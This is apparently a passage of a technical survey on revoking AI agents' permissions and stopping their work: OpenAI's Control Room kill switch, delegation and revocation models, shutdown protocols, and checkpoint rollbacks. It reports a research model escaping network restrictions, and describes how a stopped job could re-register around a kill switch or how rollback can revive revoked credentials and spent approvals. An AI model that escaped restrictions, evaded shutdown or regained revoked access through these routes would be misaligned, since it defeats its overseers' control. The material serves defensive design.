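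The experiments are small and controlled. The repeated runs restarted the same episodes, so ten refusals are not ten independent trials. In the live-model test, the experimenter set up the handle in advance and then instructed the model to reuse it. The test shows how PORTICO handles such an attempt, but not how often agents would make one. Browsers, databases and commercial online services remain untested.

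PORTICO also assumes that every action passes through it and that its catalogue of tools correctly describes what each action does. The effects of shell commands are difficult to describe, since a single line can read files, change them and contact other machines. PORTICO refuses a command it can't classify, or requires explicit approval. Closing access to a file prevents the agent from reading it again through PORTICO, but contents the agent has already read may still be in the conversation.

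### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI applied the same kind of check to the model's output. In September 2026, one of its research models found a gap in the internet restrictions around its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that a monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen. Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

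On 9 November, OpenAI's post *Control Room* announced a central service for stopping research jobs. According to the post, the service covers every research workload that generates model output, including training, evaluation and data processing. Customer products run on separate infrastructure. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI considers that infrastructure more centralised and can already take models down there.

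ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how the system authorises and stops a job. The researcher's code registers the job with Control Room, which returns an identifier that the code attaches to every request for model output. An inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job is still authorised before fulfilling each request. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark the job's identifier as stopped. The researcher's code keeps running, but the engine refuses its next request for output.

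In the terms used for the payments agent, the engine is the gate, the identifier is the reference, and the resource is the model. The design doesn't rely on the researcher's code stopping when instructed. According to Raj, OpenAI placed the check at the engine because research code is spread across many teams and changes often, while all requests for output pass through a few uniform routes, where a check is easier to maintain.

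The accounts differ slightly on when the 35-second limit begins. OpenAI says output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* gives a more precise starting point, the moment Control Room receives the instruction. OpenAI attributes the delay to caching, which it needs to handle the volume of requests, and says it is working to reduce it to zero.

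If the 35 seconds begin when the instruction arrives, they cover the cache life c and any time Control Room then takes to change its record. At an assumed rate of two requests a second,

2 × 35 = 70,

so the job could obtain up to 70 more outputs. That may be few or many, depending on the job. OpenAI has not published a typical rate, and one job may run many agents under the same identifier. A thousand agents, each at two requests a second, could obtain 70,000 outputs in the same time.

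The time people take to decide can matter far more than the cache. At the same assumed rate, a job that ran for two and a half hours after an alert would make 18,000 requests. If a reviewer took ten minutes to decide and Control Room then needed its full 35 seconds, the job would make 1,270 requests, 1,200 of them before the instruction. Removing the cache would barely change that total. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that the limit applies only after someone or something has decided to intervene.

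Control Room fails closed, so if a fault or an attack stops it, the engines deny all requests until it recovers. At launch this applied only to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Control Room can't refuse a request that never reaches it, so OpenAI also has to check whether anyone is running models outside the system, which The Insider says it does continually.

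The performance figures are OpenAI's own. CIOL notes that the company has not released independent test results or figures on how often it has used Control Room and how many of those interventions followed false alarms. The design is sound in principle, but outsiders can't yet tell whether the 35-second figure holds under heavy load or during a partial failure.

### Stopping a job under one name

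Control Room marks an identifier as stopped, and the job's own code requested that identifier. If the same code could register again and receive a new identifier, the engines would find no stop against the new one and would resume output. This could happen without any intent to evade the stop, for example if a script automatically restarts failed jobs.

The published accounts do not show whether Control Room allows this. ETV Bharat describes the process from registration to the refusal of further output, and Raj and The Indian Express describe the stop as a mark against a job's identifier, but none of them mentions a second registration. This omission is not evidence of a flaw, since OpenAI may have a safeguard that these accounts leave out.

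The registration step would be a natural place for an authorisation check, because each job that uses a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and says the company is still working towards them. If stopping a job also suspended approval of its safety case, a restarted copy couldn't register until someone had reviewed the case again. If the approval remained in force, the copy might qualify automatically.

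A new registration could also be a legitimate new grant. If a researcher has fixed the fault and someone entitled to approve the job has done so, the job should be able to run under a new identifier. But if an unattended script sent the same sequence of messages using an old approval, it would be restoring the job without authorisation. Control Room can distinguish the two cases only if registration requires evidence of approval given after the stop.

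The payments gateway has the same weakness if the agent can open its own account there. The administrator can revoke the agent's reference at noon, and the gateway can refuse every copy, but the agent could register under another name at 12:05 and receive a new reference with a fresh allowance. The revocation therefore has to apply to something the agent can't replace, such as the company's approval for any agent to spend from that account.

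## Delegated rights and unfinished work

The payments agent might give a helper agent a batch of small invoices and the right to pay them, and the helper might pass part of that right to another agent. When the administrator revokes the payments agent's permission, other agents may still hold rights that came from it, and some may have started payments that will finish without further instructions. Before calling the revocation complete, the administrator needs to know whether the payments agent can regain the right through any of them, and whether any of their work can still move money.

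### Whether a right can ever return

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies, in a general form, whether a party that lacks a right can ever obtain it. It describes a system by a table called the access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, including the subjects themselves. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a short list of operations that add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, a delegation command might test whether agent 1 holds the right "pay" and, if so, enter "pay" into agent 2's cell.

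A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not contain it just before. A system is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, however long, can leak it. The administrator can always give "pay" back to an agent, which would make every system unsafe, so Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting trusted subjects from the table before checking whether the system is safe. Their definition also covers restoration, because deleting "pay" from an agent's cell and entering it again later counts as a leak.

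Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a right can leak. Their proof builds an access matrix that behaves like a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and an "own" right links each subject to the next. Other rights record the symbol in each cell and the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, which creates a new subject when the machine moves past the tape used so far. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict whether every Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide safety for every access matrix. The result holds even for one well-chosen set of commands, with only the starting matrix varying.

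The proof relies on commands that test several rights, carry out several operations at once and create new subjects without limit. A system in which agents start other agents may well have all of these features. A cap on the number of subjects and objects makes the question answerable in principle, because the table can then take only finitely many forms. But even with three rights, five agents and ten objects (including the agents), there are 2^150 possible tables, or about 10^45. Harrison and colleagues showed that even if no command can create anything, the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the system.

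Forbidding commands that delete or destroy leaves the question undecidable, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University. Limiting each command to a single operation makes it decidable, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too restricted to be interesting. In such a system, a single command could not both start a helper agent and give it a right. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the 1976 proof about how hard this restricted case is, and supplied a corrected proof. They also repaired the argument about leaks to one particular object, such as the payment service, and concluded that this version of the question is undecidable too.

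*Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from the textbook *Computer Security*, describes a more encouraging result, also from 1976. In a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, the time needed to decide the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. It may therefore still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe, but the undecidability result means that a company can't let its delegation rules grow freely and expect a general-purpose program to check them afterwards. It should choose rules for which the answer is easy to find.

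A simple set of rules allows a party to grant a right only if an unbroken chain of grants connects that party to the owner. If the administrator's revocation leaves only the owner with the right to pay, nobody else can make a valid grant, so nobody can regain the right until the owner grants it again. Those new grants create the harder cases, because they may restore more than the owner intended.

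### Kinds of revocation

How much a new grant restores depends on what the revocation did to earlier grants. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classified revocations into eight kinds, based on three choices with two options each. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini describe the choices as follows.

| Choice | Narrower or softer option | Wider or firmer option |
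|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the direct recipient loses the right | Global: those who received it from the recipient also lose it |
| Dominance | Weak: grants from other parties remain | Strong: the revoker also cancels grants from parties that depend on the revoker |
| Resilience | Delete: the revoker removes the grant | Negative: the revoker adds a prohibition that suspends the grant |

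A local revocation suits an employee who changes jobs, while a global one suits an employee who has abused the right. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) describes how a local delete works. If the owner revokes agent 1's right, the system deletes the owner's grant to agent 1 and, if agent 1 can no longer delegate, every grant that agent 1 made. It then reissues agent 1's grants in the owner's name, so the agents that received them keep their rights without interruption. This is convenient when a company replaces one agent and wants to keep its helpers. But if an attacker had taken over agent 1, the system would reissue the attacker's grants in the owner's name.

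A revocation is resilient if a later grant cannot undo it. If the right is only deleted, another party can grant it again, and the record then does not show that the recipient ever lost it. A prohibition overrides new grants until someone withdraws it. A prohibition is therefore the firmer choice for an agent that must not make payments again, provided that few people can withdraw it.

The strength of the prohibition also depends on whose grants it blocks. Hagström and colleagues left open whether grants or prohibitions take precedence. Cramer and colleagues assume that a prohibition directly blocks only grants from the party that issued it, so agent 2 could still receive the right from someone else authorised to grant it. Cramer and Casini argue that a revocation can't be both weak and resilient, because a weak revocation leaves other parties' grants in place and a resilient one is supposed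 to overrule them.

Withdrawing a prohibition can restore many permissions at once. In Cramer and colleagues' version of weak global negative revocation, a single prohibition disables the old grants but leaves them in the record, and deleting the prohibition makes the whole chain work again. They designed it this way for temporary suspensions, but anyone who can delete the prohibition can restore the permissions of every agent in the chain.

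Revoking one party's power can restore another's permissions. Suppose a security team has blocked an agent, and the company later takes away the team's power to block. In Cramer and Casini's design, the team's blocks stop working and the agent regains its permissions. They consider this desirable, because otherwise the decisions of a party that turned out to be untrustworthy would remain in force. It would be much less desirable if the team lost its power in an ordinary reorganisation. Before making that change, the company would need to reissue any blocks it wanted to keep.

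The order of events can also affect the outcome in ways that nobody intended. In an example from Cramer and Casini, A has granted a right to both B and C. B is about to grant the same right to C, while A is about to use the strong global delete on B. C keeps its access if A acts first but loses it if B does, even though A had granted C the right directly. Agents often work in parallel, so a network delay could change the outcome.

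### A new grant that revives an old one

In the simplest case of accidental restoration, the owner grants agent 1 the right to pay, and agent 1 passes it to agent 2. The owner then revokes agent 1's right and later renews it. *ResidualAuth* describes both ways of handling the link between the two agents. A "persistent-edge" rule keeps the link in the record after agent 1 loses its right, and a "cascading" rule deletes the link.

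| Event | If the system keeps the old link | If the system deletes the old link |
|---|---|---|
| The owner grants to agent 1, which grants to agent 2 | Both can pay | Both can pay |
| The owner revokes agent 1's right | Neither can pay | Neither can pay |
| The owner renews agent 1's right | Both can pay | Only agent 1 can pay |
| Agent 1 grants to agent 2 again | No change | Both can pay |

If the system keeps the link, agent 2 regains its right without anyone making a new decision about agent 2. This counts as unauthorised restoration unless the owner knew about the old link and meant to include it. Each operation was valid, so checking them individually would find nothing wrong. Between the revocation and the renewal, the administrator's screen might also show that neither agent can pay, whichever rule the system follows.

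Under the rules in *ResidualAuth*, the dormant link is also hard to remove. Only the party that issued a grant can revoke it, and only while that party holds the right. Agent 1 therefore can't withdraw its old grant to agent 2 until its own right is renewed, and by then agent 2 has regained the right too. If the administrator revoked agent 1's permission because agent 2 had been misbehaving, even a short interval between the renewal and the withdrawal could matter.

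Deleting the link avoids this problem but creates repeated work. If an agent has 30 helpers and loses its right for ten minutes by mistake, someone or something must make 30 new grants. A company might prefer to keep the links as a list of proposals, which an authorised person could approve when renewing the right. Raising the agent's epoch at revocation would have much the same effect as deleting the links if every delegated grant carried the epoch of the grant above it, because the old links would no longer match.

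### What the record must preserve

Knowing who holds a right today is not enough to determine who should hold it after a revocation. In the main example from *ResidualAuth*, an organisation has given agent 1 a right to export data, and agent 1 has passed it to agent 2. In one version, agent 2 has the right only through agent 1. In the other, the organisation has also granted it to agent 2 directly. The same agents can export data in both versions, and each party can pass authority to the same other parties. If the organisation then revokes agent 1's right, agent 2 must stop exporting data in the first version but may continue in the second.

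The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Let N be the number of parties other than the owner. *ResidualAuth* proves that for a single right, there can be at least

2^(N(N−1)/2)

different records that look the same if one considers only who can reach whom through grants, but that require different decisions after some later sequence of events.

The proof begins with a chain in which the owner grants a right to agent 1, agent 1 grants it to agent 2, and so on. With three agents, there are three possible shortcuts, from the owner to agent 2, from the owner to agent 3, and from agent 1 to agent 3. None of them gives any agent a right it did not already have through the chain. Each shortcut may be present or absent, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible records. One can test for a particular shortcut by revoking every other grant to its recipient and checking whether the recipient still has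 the right. With ten agents there are 45 possible shortcuts and 2^45 possible records, or about 35 trillion.

This takes little storage, since 45 yes-or-no answers fit in 45 bits. Without revocation, a system would need to store only one bit per agent for each right, to record whether the agent had it. With revocation, the storage needed grows with the square of the number of agents, whether the system keeps or deletes dormant links. Allowing each agent to receive a right from only one party reduces the storage considerably, but an agent then can't hold a second, independent grant that would survive the loss of the first.

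A language model can still easily lose a small record that it has to maintain in a summary. *ResidualAuth* tested this with pairs of cases that had the same current permissions and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if both answers were correct, so one that always output "allow" would get half the individual decisions right and score zero.

Four models with publicly available weights (Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4) each attempted 16 pairs. Each model answered between 0 and 2 pairs correctly when given only an automatic extract of the history, limited to 256 tokens (pieces of words), and 15 or 16 when also given a correct decision from a trusted source. Every model scored zero when given a fake lookup that looked similar but revealed nothing about the permissions.

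These results do not show that the models reasoned badly, because the extracts could leave out the facts that decided the case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly with the full history and none with only the extract. The two extracts in every pair were identical, so no model could have used them to tell the cases apart. The high scores with trusted decisions are also less impressive than they look, since the models only had to repeat the answer they were given.

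A separate test asked Qwen and Gemma to update a written memory of up to 1,024 tokens as events arrived. Using this memory, Qwen later answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 61, compared with 94 and 88 when they received the exact record of grants. The exact record would always have fitted within the limit. Some memories had lost information needed for the answer, for example by keeping a delegated grant without the grant it depended on. Others contained the needed information, but the model still answered incorrectly. In one set, Gemma's memories passed an automatic check for 30 pairs, but it answered only 15 of them correctly.

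An agent's notes are therefore a poor place to keep the only record of who granted what. A gate that has the full record can refuse an agent's mistaken request, as one did for all eight unauthorised attempts in one of the *ResidualAuth* tests. A gate that stores only a list of current permissions can't do this, because the list doesn't show which permissions to remove after the next revocation.

### Deleting everything downstream

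The most direct response to a revocation is to delete every grant that came from the revoked one. If the grants are spread over many machines, deleting them all takes time, and the permission should stop working before the last copy is gone. *SADRA* (Rasifard, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates blocking the permission from deleting the grants. It describes a system that controls access in data centres where computers share a pool of memory over a network. When someone revokes a right that has spread to other machines, the controller at the memory sets up a fence that rejects every later request that depends on that right. Another machine may still have an old grant in its records, but a request that relies on it will fail, and the failure triggers the cleanup.

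In Rasifard and colleagues' hardware prototype, cleaning up 128 delegated grants took 528 nanoseconds, and access was refused without waiting for the clean-up. Until the clean-up finishes, the fence is much like a prohibition in Hagström and colleagues' classification, since the old grants are still recorded and only the fence stops them from working. Rasifard and colleagues also note that a system must recover its past revocations after a failure without making old grants work again.

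Deleting everything downstream can also remove too much. Suppose the finance and purchasing departments both give a helper agent permission to pay suppliers. If finance withdraws its permission, the helper should stop paying suppliers for finance but continue for purchasing. Deleting all of the helper's access would interrupt purchasing's payments, while leaving it unchanged could let the helper finish payments that finance had approved but now wants to stop.

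Zhu and Wang, in their work on long-running agents, handle this by recording every set of grants that would be enough to authorise a piece of work, as well as the set that the work is using. If either department's grant is enough for a payment, the record lists two alternatives:

{finance}, {purchasing}.

If the payment needs approval from both departments, the record lists only one:

{finance, purchasing}.

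When finance revokes its grant, a payment covered only by that grant can't continue. A payment also covered by purchasing's grant may continue if it was already using that one. If it was using finance's, the system must check the payment again and switch it to purchasing's grant, which must be valid at that time. The switch happens in a single step and can't change the payment or widen what the helper may do. Without this requirement, the helper could carry on under finance's authority by pointing to a grant it had never used.

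The weak global delete in Cramer and colleagues' account also lets an agent keep the right if it has an independent chain of grants from the owner. The delete determines who still has the right, and Zhu and Wang's scheme adds a record of which grant each piece of unfinished work depends on. That record matters when the work has already left the agent that started it.

### Stopping unfinished work

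A payment can also outlast the agent's permission outside a queue, for example if a bank has reserved the money or a message to another agent is still travelling over the network. Zhu and Wang note that the cancellation functions in MCP and A2A, common protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, only request cooperation and don't guarantee that everything has stopped.

Their proposed remedy aims for what they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant from which other permissions came. The system is quiescent for that root when no service can accept a new action that depends on it and the services have accounted for every such action they had already accepted. Work under other grants can continue.

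The process starts with a cut, in which a central ledger retires the old grant and raises its epoch so that nobody can use the old grant to create or extend permissions. In the same step, the ledger fixes a list of the services to check and the messages already in transit between them. An agent that already has permission can still use it at a service that hasn't yet been notified of the cut.

Each service must therefore install its own fence. Suppose the ledger makes its cut at noon and the payment service installs its fence at 12:02. The service refuses any payment under the old grant that arrives after the fence. A payment it accepted at 12:01 stands, but the service must issue a signed receipt identifying the payment and showing that it came before the fence. The service determines this order from its own log, so it never needs to compare its clock with the ledger's.

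Fences alone can miss messages in transit. One service may report that it has nothing waiting to go out just before it sends a message, and another may report that nothing has arrived just before the message reaches it. Both reports are true, yet work is still under way. To catch it, the system gives each message a unique identifier. Let T be the set of identifiers on the list fixed at the cut, S the set that services report sending, and R the set for which a receiving service has reported a final outcome (acceptance, refusal or expiry). All messages are accounted for only if

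S = T = R.

Comparing totals would not be enough, because one missing message and one unexpected message could cancel each other out. If a service accepts a message, the work in that message must also be finished, stopped or switched to an independent grant.

A verifier then gives one of three verdicts. It declares the old grant "quiescent" only if every service has supplied complete and consistent evidence. If it finds an open task, a missing receipt or another definite problem, the verdict is "not quiescent". If the evidence is incomplete but shows no definite problem, the verdict is "indeterminate". Waiting longer never changes either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent", so a grant may remain indeterminate for as long as a service is unreachable. This is inconvenient for administrators, but more useful than reporting success because a timer ran out.

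Zhu and Wang tested the scheme with 17 cases, each recorded in a fresh ledger. The "late action" in the table is one the test scheduled before any attempt to stop it.

| Cases | What the test did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Requested cancellation only | The late action went through both times |
| 1 | Made the cut but installed no fence | The late action went through |
| 2 | Made the cut and installed a fence | The fence blocked the late action both times |
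| 2 | Reloaded the ledger, or used a process that had opened it before the cut | The fence blocked the late action both times |
| 2 | Left a task open, or a message in transit | Not quiescent |
| 2 | Left out a fence, or used a service that gave no evidence | Indeterminate |
| 1 | Switched work to an independent grant | Quiescent, with the work allowed to continue |
| 1 | Accepted two actions before the fence | Quiescent, after a receipt for each |
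| 4 | Presented incomplete permissions, or invalid or conflicting records | Refused |

The most informative part compares the cancellation, the cut and the fence. The same action was already scheduled in each case, and only the fence stopped it. A separate checking program's results matched all 17 outcomes, and it rejected 44 altered records, including some whose digital fingerprints Zhu and Wang had recalculated to hide the changes.

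The protected actions in these tests were harmless entries in a local file. None of the tests used a real payment service, remote agent or network, and the checking program could examine only what the test had recorded. The results show that the software followed its rules in these cases, but not how often commercial services could meet the requirements or how long a full shutdown would take.

The proof of safety also requires that the list of services be complete, that every service be able to enforce a fence, and that someone be able to account for every message. If the list leaves out a route such as the treasurer's website login, a verdict of "quiescent" does not cover that route. If a listed service offers neither a fence nor a reliable account of its work, the verdict must remain indeterminate. A company that wants to be able to withdraw its agents' permissions should therefore ask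 about these features before connecting a service. Even a complete shutdown does not reverse payments that went through before the fence.

### Revoking tokens along a chain

The common standards for access tokens provide only part of what such a shutdown needs. OAuth 2.0 has a method, RFC 7009, for asking an issuer to revoke a single token. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) points out that tokens held by an agent's sub-agents can remain valid after such a request. It proposes a command that revokes permissions by agent rather than by token and can continue down the chain of delegation.

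The proposal is an individual draft by two employees of China Mobile, dated April 2026 and due to expire on 29 October 2026. It is not an adopted standard, and its security considerations section contains only "TBD". The command includes a number that sets how far the revocation spreads, where 0 means only the named agent and −1 means no limit. In the draft's example, one request revokes an agent, three sub-agents and 15 tokens. The reply lists each affected agent, which is more informative than the existing standard's simple success message. However, the reply still describes tokens and not unfinished work, so a queued payment could survive the revocation.

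The draft also allows suspension for a set number of seconds. The named agent's permission would then return without a further decision, but the person who ordered the suspension would have authorised its end in advance. The draft does not specify whether sub-agents' tokens would also revive, which is another instance of the three-party problem. It allows particular types of permission to be kept or removed, but provides no way to revoke an agent's tokens from one grantor while keeping those from another.

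In some designs, the holder of a token can add restrictions to it and pass the narrower version on without contacting the issuer. The payments agent might turn its token for 100 units into one for 10 and hand that to a helper. This is fast and limits what the helper can do, but the issuer has no record of the new token, so a revocation cascade that works through the issuer's list of tokens will miss it.

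Revoking the original token can still disable the narrower one if the payment service traces the narrower token back to the original and checks whether the original is still valid. This check requires a current record, which removes some of the benefit of working offline. Revoking the original also cuts off every helper whose token came from it. To revoke only one helper's token, the company needs an identifier for that token and a service that checks it.

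*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026), another individual draft, proposes a signed statement of revocation that a service can verify without a network connection. The service must already have the signer's key and trust it. The statement names one permission and the action it covers, so nobody can use it to cancel a different permission. It never expires, and the revoked permission can't become valid again with time. A company that wants to let the agent pay again must issue a new permission with a new identifier.

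Such a statement can prove that a revocation took place, but an offline service that has received the agent's token without one can't tell whether the permission is still valid or news of a revocation hasn't reached it yet. An agent that supplies its own documents would have no reason to include the revocation statement.

Schrock's draft therefore requires separate, recent evidence from a trusted source before a service can conclude that it knows of no revocation. For one type of permission, the service must also check for revocation and commit to the action in a single step. If the revocation comes first, the service must refuse. If the commitment comes first, the revocation prevents future use but doesn't change the record of the action. A service that can't establish the order must refuse or report that the outcome is uncertain. The draft also forbids services from treating missing, outdated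 or rolled-back records as evidence that a permission is still valid, so a service must be able to detect when someone has returned its records to an earlier state.

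## Rollback and locks that cannot be reset

People usually return records to an earlier state for good reasons. An administrator loads last night's backup after a database breaks, or a user rewinds a project to a point before an agent damaged it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agent systems save and restore their work, cites a survey commissioned by a company that sells agent software, in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. A revocation is also a change to a record, so a rollback, which returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint, can undo the revocation along with the damage.

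### How a checkpoint undoes a revocation

Suppose the harness saves the payments agent's state at 11:55, including a list of permitted actions that contains "pay". At noon the administrator takes "pay" off the list. The agent crashes at 12:05, the harness loads the 11:55 checkpoint, and "pay" is back on the list. If the gate in front of the payment service relies on this list, it will accept payments again. This is a restoration in the strict sense, because the agent had no way to make payments for five minutes and then regained one without a new grant. If the payment service keeps its own record, the rollback doesn't change that record, and the agent's next payment request fails.

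Garfinkel and Rosenblum described the same problem for virtual machines in their 2005 paper *When Virtual is Harder than Real*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, so users can save, copy and rewind it much as they would a file. Computer maintenance tools are designed for machines whose history runs in a straight line, but a virtual machine's history is more like a tree, because users can go back to an earlier point and continue from there. They warned that rolling back a virtual machine can re-enable disabled accounts and passwords, bring retired encryption keys back into use and undo firewall changes.

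Rollback can restore a deleted secret. To make rollback possible, the software that runs a virtual machine has to log the machine's state, and the log may contain data that the machine has since destroyed. Similarly, deleting the payments agent's token from its memory at noon leaves a copy in the 11:55 checkpoint.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed keeping security records where a rollback cannot change them. A login system could run outside the virtual machine, or the machine could keep its accounts and firewall rules in separate storage that is not rolled back. They thought most sites would need some of each. For an agent, this means recording the revocation at the payment service or gateway and leaving that record out of the agent's checkpoints.

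The advice is two decades old, but it is newly relevant because agents carry so much state from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts permissions and credentials as part of this lasting state, along with memories and unfinished commitments. The survey covers 435 works and found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve such state than on how to govern or recover it.

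### What a checkpoint covers

Whether a rollback undoes the noon revocation depends on what the checkpoint includes. Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and sorted their checkpoints into three scopes.

| Scope | Examples | What a rollback restores | Where it could undo the noon revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, progress, results, pending steps | An approval in the agent's log |
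| Workspace | Hermes, Cline | Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | A settings file in the project |
| Whole environment | E2B | All the sandbox's files and memory, including running programs | Any record inside the sandbox |

Old checkpoints can remain usable for a long time. LangGraph sets no default limit on how many it keeps, and E2B keeps its snapshots until someone deletes them. A checkpoint from last spring may therefore contain an approval that the company revoked in the summer.

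None of these systems rolls back the outside world, which includes payment services, mailboxes and the company's own staff records. Let K be the set of components that the checkpoint covers. If the system saves them at time t₁ and restores them at time t₂, the agent resumes from

(saved state of K at t₁, other components, outside world at t₂).

The "other components" are the parts of the agent system that the checkpoint leaves out. They may still be in their current state, or they may have restarted from something older than the checkpoint, such as a configuration file from that morning.

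Saved state can therefore rest on assumptions that no longer hold. Wu and colleagues express this with a test Γ(s, W), which equals 1 if the judgements stored in the saved state s are valid in the outside world W, and 0 otherwise. For the payments agent's approval,

Γ(approval, world at 11:55) = 1,
Γ(approval, world at 12:05) = 0.

They call this an external state mismatch. In their example, an agent saves a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents. One employee leaves, a rollback restores the old list, and the agent sends documents to the former employee. Nothing would cause the mail service to block the message. The payments agent's mismatch, by contrast, is harmless if the payment service checks its own record.

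Wu and colleagues measured how often rollback goes wrong by running 347 tasks from two collections of agent tests on each of five systems, or 1,735 runs in total. They then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for five kinds of failure.

| Failure after the rollback | Runs affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out internal state that the agent needed | 1,166 | 67.2% |
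| The saved parts came from different moments | 489 | 28.2% |
| The saved state no longer matched the outside world | 198 | 11.4% |
| Repeating a step gave a different result | 1,174 | 67.7% |
| An outside effect remained, but the agent's record of it was gone | 40 | 2.3% |

A more complete checkpoint solves only some of these problems. E2B saves the whole sandbox and had neither of the first two failures, yet its saved state failed to match the outside world in 55 of 347 runs. LangGraph had 99 such mismatches, while CrewAI and Cline had none. Wu and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by these results, because the systems save checkpoints at different points in a task.

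The 11.4% covers any outside change that could make a task fail or alter its outcome, so it is also not the rate at which revoked permissions return. Most of the tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, which helps to explain why the last failure in the table was so rare. An office agent that works with email and payments all day would have more opportunities for both outside changes and that failure.

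Vague wording makes mismatches harder to catch. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in the agents' saved state that depend on context, such as "now" and "current state", and they recommend saving specific values instead. A gate can compare "approval 7, issued at 9:00 for 100 units" with the present record, but it has nothing to check in a note that "payments are currently approved".

Rollback can also hide a permission from the people who would want to revoke it. Suppose an agent asks a cloud service for a new credential and crashes after the service creates it but before the agent records it. After a rollback, the agent asks again and receives a second credential. The first remains active, and an administrator who later revokes everything on the agent's list will miss it. The cloud service's list would show both, so it is the better place to start when revoking credentials.

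### Used approvals that return

A single-use approval should expire as soon as someone uses it. *ACRFence* describes how an insider could rewind an agent to reuse such an approval, and tests this attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the language model Qwen3-32B with a simulated approval service. The service accepted both attempts at reuse when it checked only the approval's signature, but refused every attempt when it also kept a record of used approvals.

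Two attempts are a very small sample, but the result follows from the design because using an approval doesn't change its signature. The test doesn't measure how many real services have this flaw.

The same test found that a rollback can also cause duplicate payments. Many banks detect accidental duplicates by a unique reference on each request. An ordinary program sends the same reference when it repeats a request, but a language model may generate a new one after a rollback, so the bank treats the repeat as a new payment. The simulated bank paid twice on a single approval in all 10 trials with a rollback and in none of the 10 without one. A service can prevent this by linking each payment to its approval and accepting each approval only once.

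*ACRFence* proposes a more general defence, a proxy that records every irreversible action. After a rollback, a separate language model would compare each new request with the record. If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, the proxy would return the old result without repeating the action. If it had a different purpose, such as paying someone else, the proxy would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. The proxy would also warn the agent before it reused a spent credential. Nobody had built this defence when the paper appeared, and the model could make mistakes or someone could deliberately deceive it. A plain record of used approvals is less flexible but does not depend on a model's judgement.

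That record must survive a rollback. *ACRFence* cites a user's 2024 report about Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing passwords and keys. The user reported that a single-use token used to create a snapshot of Vault's database reappeared when the database was restored, and nobody could revoke it. The snapshot had probably captured the token before Vault deleted it. The server did keep a record, but restoring the snapshot replaced it with an older one.

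Restoring less data reduces the risk. HashiCorp's *Recover discrete data from a snapshot* describes a feature of the paid edition that recovers individual secrets without rolling back the whole system. An administrator who needs one lost password can therefore leave unrelated revocations in place. But if a colleague deleted that password to withdraw someone's access, recovering it may restore the access.

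### Records that only move forward

A non-resettable lock is a record of revocation that can move forward but can't return to an earlier value. If v(t) is its value after the t-th operation, then

v(t+1) ≥ v(t)

for every operation available to anyone the lock is meant to stop. Those operations include crashing or restarting the machine and loading a backup. A kernel's one-way switch loses its effect when the process or machine restarts, so it doesn't meet this condition.

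The simplest such lock is a monotonic counter, which a program can read or raise but never lower. At 11:55 the counter stands at 7, and the gateway saves its list of permissions with the number 7 attached. At noon the administrator revokes the agent's permission, the counter rises to 8, and the gateway saves the new list with the number 8. If someone later loads the 11:55 list, the gateway compares the two numbers:

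saved state 7, trusted counter 8, restart refused.

The gateway must also be able to detect whether anyone has changed the 7 to an 8. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, can seal a saved state by encrypting it with a key specific to the device. *TEE Is Not a Healer* explains that the hardware can later confirm that it wrote the state, but not that the state is the most recent one. The seal therefore protects the number from alteration, but the gateway still needs the counter to check that the number is current. Intel lists this kind of protection for stored data as one purpose of the counters it provided with SGX, its trusted execution environment.

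The comparison has to happen somewhere the agent can't avoid. If only the harness performs it, someone could load the old checkpoint into another harness and use the token it contains. It is safer to put the counter behind the gateway, whose record decides whether payments go through. This also stops anyone from loading an old copy of the gateway's database to lower the epoch described earlier.

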